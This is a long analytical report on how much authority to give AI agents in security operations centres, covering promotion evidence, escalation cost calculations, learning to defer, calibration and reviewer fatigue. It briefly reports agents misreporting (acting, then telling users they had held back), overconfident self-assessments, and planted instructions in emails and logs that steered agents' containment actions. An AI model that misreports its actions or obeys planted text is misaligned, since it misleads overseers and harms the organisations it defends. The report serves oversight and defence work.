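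This asymmetry makes sense because an agent with too little authority mostly wastes time, while one with too much can take a company offline. However, an agent that has never needed a correction can't improve on zero, so the rule, read literally, would never promote it. More seriously, a low correction rate could mean that the agent is good or that its reviewer has stopped checking. The paper recommends occasionally planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Its pilot used another AI model to judge the quality of written advice on 40 to 60 prompts per condition. The pilot did not test the promotion rules.

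An agent's error rate is hard to establish for actions it rarely takes. If it makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as roughly *3/n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 correct laptop isolations, that upper limit is 1%. A SOC that isolates an important server 30 times in several years can only rule out error rates above about 10%, even with a perfect record. Because the actions that most need evidence are the rarest, organisations have to supplement live results with rehearsals, simulated attacks and shadow mode.

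Each increase in authority should require a different kind of evidence. Before the SOC relies heavily on an agent's recommendations, it should compare them with what investigations eventually found, not just with what analysts approved. Before the agent performs reversible actions alone, the team should rehearse the rollback and measure override times during the hours the agent will work. For high-impact actions, Kang and colleagues add independent validation, formal authorisation and proof that the organisation can pay for the damage. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers AI agents that run computer networks, also makes greater autonomy conditional on tighter limits on tools, stronger evidence and clear triggers for rollback. It describes this as a qualitative rule, not a measured result.

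An agent should not be able to supply all the evidence for expanding its own authority. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose a ceiling on that authority, which the user sets and the agent cannot raise. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink freely but grows only with evidence. Test results from the agent's own session may justify more authority within the ceiling, but they don't protect against an agent that an attacker has manipulated. That protection requires something outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluator or a new human signature. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if a separate monitor checks every relevant action, correctly identifies its effects and is beyond the agent's control, but these conditions are hard to meet in an old corporate network.

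Permission can also go out of date. After a new model, a new tool or a move from testing to live deployment, an agent's record may no longer describe the current agent. Zhang and Zhang would suspend a permission after any change that its original terms did not cover. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, repeats earlier tests and automatically demotes an agent if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

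The agent may stay the same while its surroundings change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that gives each state of an agent's authority a version number and checks the number again just before an action takes effect. In the paper's example, a trading agent queues an order, the agent's limits tighten, and the system rejects the order because its version number is out of date. In a SOC, the same check could cancel a queued isolation if the engineers corrected their ticket in the meantime. Shajari tested the mechanism only in simulated trading.

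Automatic demotion could take away a cyber defence agent's authority during an attack. Weber and Taneja would demote an agent whose inputs look too unfamiliar, but a new kind of attack is likely to produce such inputs. An intruder could also set off false alarms on purpose until the agent loses its authority, then begin the real attack while decisions queue for the one analyst on the night shift. A SOC should therefore decide in advance which simple protective actions an agent can still take after a demotion.

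### Is autonomy one scale?

All these schemes rank autonomy in some way, but Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that no single ranking exists. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, so a large team of engineers directed them closely. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

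Bradshaw and colleagues also object that it is often unclear which of two arrangements has the higher level of autonomy. For example, an agent that silently suspends accounts and one that isolates servers after a two-minute countdown have no obvious order. They add that levels encourage designers to divide up tasks when they should be asking how the machine can make its behaviour clear to the people working with it. They cite a task force of the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that recommended abandoning the debate over definitions of levels. The criticism also applies to adjustable autonomy, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues list in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* among the approaches that rely on levels.

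The equation *H = 1 − A* holds only if A means the share of decisions the agent makes without approval and H means the share that people approve. H doesn't measure how much control people have. An exhausted analyst who approves every isolation without reading the evidence has very little control, even though H is high. A supervisor who understands an independent agent and can reverse its actions in seconds has a good deal of control despite a low H. If an agent must wait for approval while nobody is on duty, neither the agent nor any person has control, and the intruder benefits. SecODD avoids confusing approval with control by measuring the chance of an override separately from the agent's control state.

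Setting levels action by action answers part of the objection. In the passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the Defense Science Board itself notes that a mission consists of many changing functions, and that each can have its own division of work between person and computer. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) takes this approach to critical infrastructure, where different functions may have different kinds of human oversight at the same time. An organisation then needs to decide only who may isolate servers, who may suspend accounts, and when, rather than which action is "higher".

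Setting an autonomy level for each action does not limit the combined effect of multiple actions. An agent allowed to suspend one account at a time could suspend a thousand in a row, causing a mass lockout that nobody authorised. Each action therefore needs both a level and a limit on its total effect, such as five accounts an hour. A level also does not make the agent understandable to the analyst who supervises it.

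### An example for eight actions

The table shows how a medium-sized company might assign authority. The levels and conditions are examples, and the undo times are guesses that each organisation would have to replace with times from its own rehearsals.

| Defensive action | Autonomy level | Condition | Undo time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context to an alert | Agent acts alone | Read-only access to the logs | Seconds |
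| Close an alert as harmless | Agent acts alone; analysts check a sample | Known harmless pattern, no important asset | Seconds to reopen, but nobody can recover the lost time |
| Block one outside address | Agent acts, then informs an analyst | Two sources of evidence; the block expires after a day | Minutes |
| End a user's sessions and demand a new login | Agent acts, then informs an analyst | Ordinary user; hourly limit | Minutes, once the user passes the check |
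| Suspend one employee's account | Agent acts, then informs an analyst | Not an administrator; hourly limit; help desk on duty | Under an hour |
| Isolate one laptop | Agent acts, then informs an analyst | Two independent signs of attack; rehearsed reconnection | Minutes, or a day if someone must visit |
| Isolate an important server | Agent recommends; one analyst approves | Agent has checked planned changes and whether files still open | Minutes to reconnect, possibly days to repair interrupted work |
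| Revoke every credential | Agent recommends; two named people approve | Evidence of widespread theft; narrower measures have failed | Days |

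## When should the system ask a person, and what should it do while it waits?

A company that requires an analyst's approval before its agent isolates an important server still has to decide what happens to the server while the agent waits, what the agent should do if nobody answers, and which other actions are worth asking about. These decisions depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

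### The threshold for acting

Take an agent that cannot ask anyone. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C the cost of wrongly acting and L the cost of wrongly holding back. Acting is a mistake only if there is no attack, so it costs (1 − p)C on average. Holding back is a mistake only if there is one, so it costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which simplifies to:

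*p > C/(C + L)*

Suppose wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $1,000 in lost work, and leaving an infected laptop connected costs $99,000. The threshold is a 1% chance of infection, so the agent should isolate the laptop even when the alert is probably false. If wrongly isolating a server costs as much as missing an attack on it, the threshold is 50%.

Someone has to choose C and L, and reasonable people will choose differently. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) trains a containment agent by rewarding and penalising its decisions, and tries several sets of penalties. One puts detection first, another penalises false alarms more heavily than missed attacks, and a third is a compromise. The sets suit organisations with different priorities, and none is correct in a technical sense.

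Asking a person adds a third option. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the general rule that consulting an expert pays when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. In a SOC, most of the fee is usually delay. If the attack does damage d before the reply arrives, and the reviewer is right with probability r, asking costs on average:

*p[rd + (1 − r)L] + (1 − p)(1 − r)C*

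The first part of the formula covers a real attack. A correct reviewer stops it after damage d, while a mistaken one lets it do its full damage L. The second part covers a harmless event, where only a mistaken reviewer causes any loss. The formula leaves out the reviewer's time, which matters more as questions accumulate.

### Why a time limit was not enough

A system that chooses only once between asking and acting also has no plan for when nobody replies. Scerri and colleagues met this problem in Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that their research group at the University of Southern California used in its daily work in 2000. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. The hardest thing for Friday to judge was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this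 better, but might be away from a computer.

The first version of Friday learned from users' answers which decisions to make alone and which to refer to them. When it referred a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday decided alone if the user had not replied within five minutes. One copy of Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

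The time limit stopped the assistant from waiting indefinitely, but it did so by returning the decision to the assistant after five minutes without a reply. The assistant had good reason to ask, and it had no more information than when it asked.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that continues until someone makes the decision. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself. D stands for an action that gains time but has a drawback, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. An agent following HDHA asks the human, gains time, keeps waiting for the human, and finally decides alone.

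To compare strategies, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is by any given moment, what waiting costs, and what it would cost to buy more time. Scerri and colleagues prove three results from these quantities:

- The agent should eventually take the decision back if the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the benefit of having the person decide. If waiting costs do not accelerate and a reply stays equally likely from one minute to the next, the best plan may be to wait indefinitely.
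- Buying time is worthwhile when it saves more in expected waiting costs than it costs. In the case they plot, it helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. Someone who is asleep won't answer in the extra time, and someone at a desk will answer without it.
- No fixed number of delays is best in every situation.

The new version of Friday calculated its strategy from such estimates. The researchers estimated that users took an average of five minutes to reply at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. Friday monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months without repeating the earlier version's serious mistakes. It still made small mistakes, such as asking a few minutes too early, and some users began arriving early in case Friday decided they were late.

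The evidence is limited because the system's builders were also among its users, and their model assumed that a user who replied was always right. Still, there are few records of people living with such a system for months. In simulations of other situations, about 70% of the best strategies transferred control more than once.

As colleagues' time became more valuable, Friday at first asked in more situations, because its own mistakes also did more harm. Beyond a certain point it asked in fewer, because waiting for a slow reply did too much harm. Fast-moving attacks put a SOC beyond that point for some decisions, unless it can gain time with little disruption.

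### The server, in figures

The server with the mass file renaming shows how much extra time can be worth. All figures here are invented, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

The agent estimates a 0.5 probability of ransomware. Wrongly isolating the server mid-migration does 1,000 units of damage. A real attack does 20 units a minute for 50 minutes, or 1,000 in total. Isolating the server during a real attack does no extra damage. The reviewer is right 95% of the time, whether or not the attack is real.

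If the agent isolates the server at once, the loss is 1,000 when the renaming is harmless, for an average loss of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. If it does nothing, the loss is 1,000 when the attack is real, so the average is also 500. The probability is exactly at the threshold, so the basic rule favours neither action.

Now suppose the agent asks and the reply takes ten minutes. A real attack causes a loss of 200 in that time. The reviewer then stops it in 95% of cases and lets it continue until the loss reaches 1,000 in the other 5%, so the average loss from a real attack is 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 240. If the renaming is harmless, the wait causes no loss, but the reviewer wrongly orders isolation in 5% of cases. Each wrong isolation causes a loss of 1,000, so the average is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average loss is 0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 50 = 145.

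Each minute of waiting adds 0.5 × 0.95 × 20 = 9.5 to the loss from asking. The total loss for a wait of t minutes, up to the 50-minute limit, is therefore 50 + 9.5t, which reaches 500 at about 47 minutes. The fixed 50 comes from the reviewer's mistakes, and a faster reply does not reduce it.

The agent can also throttle the server before it asks, slowing the server's file changes and network connections without cutting them off. This is the equivalent of postponing the meeting. Suppose that throttling reduces an attack's damage from 20 to 2 a minute, but causes a loss of 1 a minute in delayed work if the server is harmless. After ten minutes, the average loss is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69 for a real attack and 10 + 50 = 60 for a harmless migration, or 64.5 overall. After an hour, the two losses are 164 and 110, or 137 overall.

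| Response | If it is an attack | If it is harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Ask, reply in 10 minutes | 240 | 50 | 145 |
| Throttle and ask, reply in 10 minutes | 69 | 60 | 64.5 |
| Throttle and ask, reply in 60 minutes | 164 | 110 | 137 |

An hour's wait with throttling costs slightly less than a ten-minute wait without it. A SOC with these costs would gain more from a reliable way to throttle the server than from pressing its analysts to answer faster.

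However, with a ten-minute reply and no throttling, asking is the best choice only when the probability of attack is between about 6% and 80%. Below that range the agent should do nothing, and above it the agent should isolate the server immediately. Throttling raises the upper limit to about 93%. If the agent finds that most of the renamed files no longer open, the probability could easily exceed even 93%, in which case the agent should isolate the server without waiting for a reply.

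The 95% reviewer accuracy is the most generous assumption. With even odds and a ten-minute wait, asking without throttling is worthwhile only if the reviewer is right at least about 56% of the time. If the reviewer guessed, the average loss would be 550, which is worse than not asking.

### Deciding which cases to hand over

The calculation assumes the probability of attack is known, but an agent has to estimate it and may do so badly. Machine-learning researchers have developed two related methods for deciding which cases a model should leave to someone else.

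In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold should reduce errors among the cases it answers, but leaves more cases unanswered. Learning to defer also accounts for who will handle those unanswered cases. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) draws the same distinction between the two approaches, and notes that in learning to defer the fallback is usually a human expert whose performance the system models explicitly.

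For example, an agent might be 70% sure that a login is malicious. A selective classifier with an 80% threshold would abstain. But if analysts judge this kind of login correctly only 60% of the time, a system that had learned when to defer would make the decision itself.

Both methods work best when the agent's confidence is calibrated, so that, for instance, about nine in ten of the alerts it rates at 0.9 turn out to be attacks. Suppose the agent rates the server alert at 0.95 when only half of such alerts are real. It would isolate the server at once, calculating an average loss of 50, when the true average would be 500. Throttling the server and asking a person would have led to a loss of 64.5.

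Calibration alone is not enough for deciding which alerts to escalate. If half of all alerts are attacks, an agent that rates every alert at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish attacks from false alarms. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI models estimate whether proposed software fixes were correct. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction almost eliminated the gap between stated confidence and actual success. But this kind of correction keeps the estimates in the same order, and the model ranked a successful fix above a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

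Training can improve both qualities to some extent. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its task. In a simulated household, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the agent's confidence indicated which tasks it would probably fail, but it was less reliable at separating good and bad attempts at the same task. A SOC agent with the same skill might correctly report low confidence on server isolations in general but fail to detect that a particular investigation has gone wrong. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used a model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence, and their estimates predicted success better than methods based on the model's output.

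Another approach gives the agent's uncertainty a statistical guarantee. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which draws on labelled past cases to produce, for each new case, a set of possible answers with a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including the right one. If the set contains one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise it sends the case to the expert best suited to it. For the server, the system could act if the set contained only "ransomware", but would send the case to an expert if it contained both "ransomware" and "migration". The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones, and attackers try to make their attacks look different.

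A deployed agent often learns whether it was right only in the cases it hands over. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, point out that a system may become overconfident after a few lucky results, stop asking about that kind of case, and so never get the answers that would correct it. Their algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy on kinds of cases that people have rarely checked, and asks about them more often at first. It also accounts for the length of the review queue. For example, if an error counts as a loss of 100 and one more review as a loss of 20, including the extra delay for later cases, the system should ask whenever its accuracy is below 80%. If a backlog raises the loss from a review to 60, it should ask only when its accuracy is below 40%.

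Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematical and medical questions and assumed that the experts were always right. In a SOC, the analyst can be wrong too. Montreuil and colleagues show that an expert with predictable errors can still be useful, like a weather forecaster whose temperatures are always two degrees too high. An analyst who approves nearly every isolation at night might also be predictable in this way, but the SOC can only correct for this if it knows what really happened. It can find out by investigating a random sample of cases, including some that the agent never escalated.

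### What a written policy has to settle

An escalation policy turns these calculations into instructions that people and software can follow at any hour. It has to specify what triggers a request, who receives it, what evidence to show them, when they must reply, who the backup is, and what the system does by default if nobody answers.

According to Scerri and colleagues, some earlier systems asked a person when the expected benefit of asking was greater than that of acting alone. Others asked when they were uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when they were unable to make the decision. Uncertainty alone is a weak trigger because it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do.

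The recipient needs the authority to decide and enough knowledge to decide well, but one person may have the authority and another the knowledge. The night analyst can approve the isolation, but only the engineers know whether they are migrating files. The agent might therefore ask the analyst for a decision and, at the same time, ask the engineers whether the migration is running. The engineers can answer yes or no without judging any security evidence. The policy should identify both recipients by their role on the rota, because a message to a shared mailbox leaves it unclear who has to answer.

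*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) recommends that an agent justifying containment put its conclusion first and explain the trade-off between protecting data, keeping systems available and keeping the business running. The agent should also cite concrete evidence, such as log records, and predict what will happen if nobody acts. This is a good list, but the agent can use every item on it to argue for the action it has already chosen. A reviewer also needs to know the evidence against that action and what the agent has not checked. For the server, the message should mention that an engineer planned a migration for last week and that nobody has confirmed whether it happened.

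The deadline should depend on how much loss each minute of waiting adds. In the worked example, a minute adds 9.5 without throttling and 1.45 with it, so one standard time limit for all escalations makes little sense. The agent should also update its message if the evidence changes during the wait. Otherwise the analyst may approve an isolation that is no longer justified.

Having a second person to contact can help more than having a first person who answers faster. Suppose the agent throttles the server at ten past three and the night analyst doesn't answer. If nobody else receives the question until the morning shift arrives at eight, the average cost is 470.5, barely less than the cost of isolating the server at the start. If the agent phones a second person after ten minutes and gets an answer ten minutes later, the cost is 79.

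What the agent should do if nobody replies is the hardest part to choose, and "act when the time runs out" is a poor general rule. Suppose the agent hasn't throttled the server and ten minutes pass without a reply. A real attack would already have done damage of 200, which isolation can't undo, so isolation can now prevent at most 800. The loss from isolating the server by mistake is still 1,000, so the probability of attack needed to justify isolation has risen from 50% to 1,000/(1,000 + 800), or about 56%. If the probability is 50% and the agent must either isolate the server or leave it connected, it should now leave it connected. The result would be different if the intruder could go on to reach other servers.

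If the agent can throttle the server, a better default is to keep it slow and continue calling people. With these figures, throttling does less harm than isolating the server at the start, as long as someone answers within about five hours. It is also harder for an attacker who knows the policy to exploit. If the agent isolated the server whenever nobody answered, an intruder could cause an outage by imitating ransomware at night, and if it did nothing, the intruder could simply attack then.

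### Who decides when to ask

An operator can set fixed triggers for asking a person or let the agent judge when it needs help. Fixed triggers are easy to read and test, and an intruder can't persuade the agent to ignore them if separate software enforces them. But they produce unnecessary questions and miss situations nobody foresaw. Letting the agent decide could avoid both problems, but the case for doing so depends on how good its judgement is.

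Tests published in 2026 are mostly discouraging. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment with 100 software tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the finished work and gave an average probability of success of 77%, but it had solved only 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed fixes that received a confident prediction of success from 72% to 45%.

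Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for help. They removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let the agents question a simulated person. Many of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The four models completed 75 to 89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide when to ask. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked questions about 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 about 61%. Claude more often recognised that it was stuck, but sometimes submitted its work anyway.

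The test is strict, because an agent fails if it leaves a single gap unresolved. The simulated person is also always right and never busy, so the agents had good reason to ask. Encouragingly, training a smaller model to ask useful questions improved its results, and the gains carried over between database tasks and programming in both directions.

Models may lack the skill a SOC most needs, which is knowing when not to act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence, which also makes the renamed files difficult, was the hardest category, with an average of 28%.

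The models were no more cautious when an action would change something than when the task only called for a report. When the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user it had held back, so a SOC has to check the record of actions as well as the agent's own account.

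*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) comes closest to the work of a SOC. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker moved from a phishing email to stolen credentials and then towards stealing data. The models took containment action in 62.5 to 100% of incidents, and took at least one wrong containment action in 45 to 82.5%. They identified the real threat when they acted, but often contained harmless systems as well. They checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38 to 54% of their containment actions. The attacker also planted misleading instructions in emails and logs, and the most effective kind influenced the models' actions in 15 to 25% of incidents.

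The agents in the simulation could not ask a person, so it measured restraint but not escalation. It also had no human analysts for comparison. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it, which may have encouraged the models to use these tools.

The stronger models released since these tests may do better, but greater ability does not guarantee it. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than earlier ones, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at completing tasks but worse at recognising when to stop.

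On this evidence, an operator should fix the triggers for the most harmful actions and let the agent ask additional questions. Vallabhaneni and colleagues combine the two in their SOC design. The agent needs approval to change infrastructure, must escalate whenever its uncertainty passes a set limit, and must supply a script for undoing each action it proposes. Similarly, Electric Elves let users forbid its agent, Friday, to act alone in particular circumstances, and Friday then planned the best strategy within those limits.

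Operators can also set fixed rules that make an agent ask a person in some of the situations that agents are known to handle badly. For example, separate software could require the agent to ask whenever the ransomware detector raises an alarm but a sample of the renamed files still opens, so that the agent doesn't have to recognise the conflict itself. The SOC still depends on the agent's judgement in situations that no rule covers. It can measure that judgement in drills by withholding a necessary fact, as Trinh and colleagues did, and counting how often the agent asks for it before acting.

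## How many escalations can a reviewer handle?

The example of the renamed files assumed that the reviewer had nothing else to do and would reply after ten minutes. If the agent also asks about other cases, each extra question delays the other answers and may make the reviewer less careful with all of them. Asking more often can therefore make an organisation less safe.

### One reviewer and a queue

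Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of the delay. In its simplest model, questions arrive at random and one reviewer answers them in order, taking longer over some than others. If λ questions arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the average time from question to answer, in hours, is:

*W = 1/(μ − λ)*

Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes on average to handle an escalation, and so can handle 12 an hour. If six arrive an hour, the average time from escalation to answer is ten minutes. At ten an hour it is 30 minutes, and at 11 it is 60. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing.

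In the server example, asking without throttling was worthwhile only if the answer came within about 47 minutes. Individual waits vary widely around the average. At ten questions an hour, about one answer in five takes longer than 47 minutes, and at eleven an hour, nearly half do. The ten-minute reply requires a reviewer who is idle half the time, which a manager may well see as waste.

At 11 questions an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average time to get an answer from 60 minutes to just over six. Putting urgent questions first also helps, but only if the agent can tell which ones are urgent. If two of the 11 are urgent, their answers take about ten and a half minutes on average, while the other nine take 71 minutes.

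The formula assumes that a reviewer's accuracy doesn't change with the length of the queue. In practice, a reviewer can clear a backlog by reading less of each case, which shortens waits but makes the answers worse. A SOC that measures only response time will record this as an improvement.

### How much work analysts already have

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows a long run of mostly unimportant alerts. It was a problem in SOCs long before AI agents began escalating questions to people. In 2013, intruders stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target, although its new detection tool had spotted their malware. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts how a team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's security staff had also turned off the tool's ability to delete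 the malware automatically.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, five of them British. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms. The 99% in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst's remark, not a measurement. It mostly refers to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match their rule but have a legitimate cause. For example, one company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off the alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table from a database.

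Kokulu and colleagues found in 2019 that SOC practitioners did not consider false alarms a significant problem. The two findings may be compatible if analysts can dismiss most benign triggers at a glance.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the rarity of real attacks. Suppose ten of 100,000 logins in a day are malicious, and a detector catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so 99% of its alarms are false.

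Most of the recent figures on workload come from companies that sell alert-handling software, and the figures disagree. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) repeats a much-cited 2023 survey by the vendor Vectra AI, in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day on average, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false. Security Boulevard's *Anton's Alert Fatigue* (2024) quotes a version in which 83% is instead the share of analysts who complained of false alarms.

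TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by the AI security vendor Crogl. The average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. If all seven did nothing else for eight hours, each investigated alert would get about two minutes of one person's time. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), another vendor survey, a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average, with a median of about 45, so "investigate" almost certainly refers to different work in the two surveys.

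The mean in Prophet's survey is misleading because the largest organisations pulled it up to nearly 1,000 alerts a day, while the median organisation received about 100. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives the sample as 250 security professionals, who said their teams left 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Sixty percent said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. This is worrying, but respondents were answering from memory, and the figure doesn't show how often ignored alerts become incidents.

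Logs give a firmer count of alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one working SOC between 2018 and 2022, or roughly 79,000 a day. Nobody could read that many, so the count reflects what the software recorded more than what analysts did.

An AI agent that triages alerts should pass on far fewer than it receives, but they will tend to be the difficult ones. The median organisation gets 100 alerts a day. If its agent escalates one in ten, and each takes 45 minutes to review, those ten cases take seven and a half hours, nearly a full shift for one analyst. The reviewer in the queue, who answers 12 questions an hour, must be getting much simpler questions or relying heavily on the agent's summary.

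Many SOCs have few people to share the work. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), from a security training organisation, reports that the most common size is two to ten people and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so ten people working 40 hours each can keep only two on duty at all times, before accounting for holidays and sickness.

### Tiredness and learned indifference

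The term "alert fatigue" covers at least two problems. Analysts may tire and miss things they would have noticed at the start of the shift. They may also have learned that a certain kind of alert is nearly always harmless, and so ignore it even when rested. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* calls this habit rational, citing Alahmadi and colleagues and a 2025 review of alert fatigue by Tariq and colleagues. A break may help tired analysts, but it won't make the alerts more reliable.

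*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) is one of the few direct tests of how false alarms affect people. Participants judged simulated alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms was slower, and a smaller share of the alarms it called real were real. This drop in precision is hard to interpret, because precision falls when real attacks are rarer even if people judge each alarm just as well. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms change how people work.

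### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy depends on how often the system escalates actions. The reviewer oversees a coding agent that can delete files or deploy software. A "guard" program scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100 and escalates any that reach a threshold.

Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions by hand and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Three AI personas then labelled the same actions. Each persona was a language model told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, which shows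 that the instructions changed the model's tolerance for risk. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did.

The model gives the reviewer's reliability *r* after *ℓ* reviews as:

*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there. If the guard escalates all 125 actions and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, the reviewer misses none of them in the first 25 reviews, an average of 41% in the next 40 and 80% in the last 60, or about 52% overall. Turan's simulation gives 57%, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the list.

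The table shows the share of actions that the guard should escalate to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Reviewer capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking less often helps here because the guard drops mostly harmless actions, so the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones sooner. Dropping questions at random would let more dangerous actions through, because an action that the guard allows by itself has no chance of being caught, while even the most tired reviewer in the model catches one dangerous action in five. If the guard could show the reviewer the riskiest actions first, adding the rest at the end would do no harm in this model, but an agent at work usually can't hold back its actions until someone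 has sorted them.

Increasing a reviewer's capacity helps at least as much as improving the escalation threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees every action lets through 39% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 at the best possible escalation rate. The 42% is still a terrible result. The guard was weak on these hard cases and could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too.

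Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and says that the existence of a best escalation rate below 100% follows from this assumption. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, never takes a break and never keeps anyone waiting. Anyone who can make a system ask many questions can also overload its reviewer on purpose.

### Methods that allow for fatigue or limited capacity

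Turan credits the idea of a tiring expert to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, is a form of learning to defer that also takes into account how many cases the expert has already handled. Zhang and colleagues assume that the expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. FALCON is trained by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits. Sending the expert an easy case now makes them less reliable on a hard one later, so FALCON has to account for future cases when it assigns each one.

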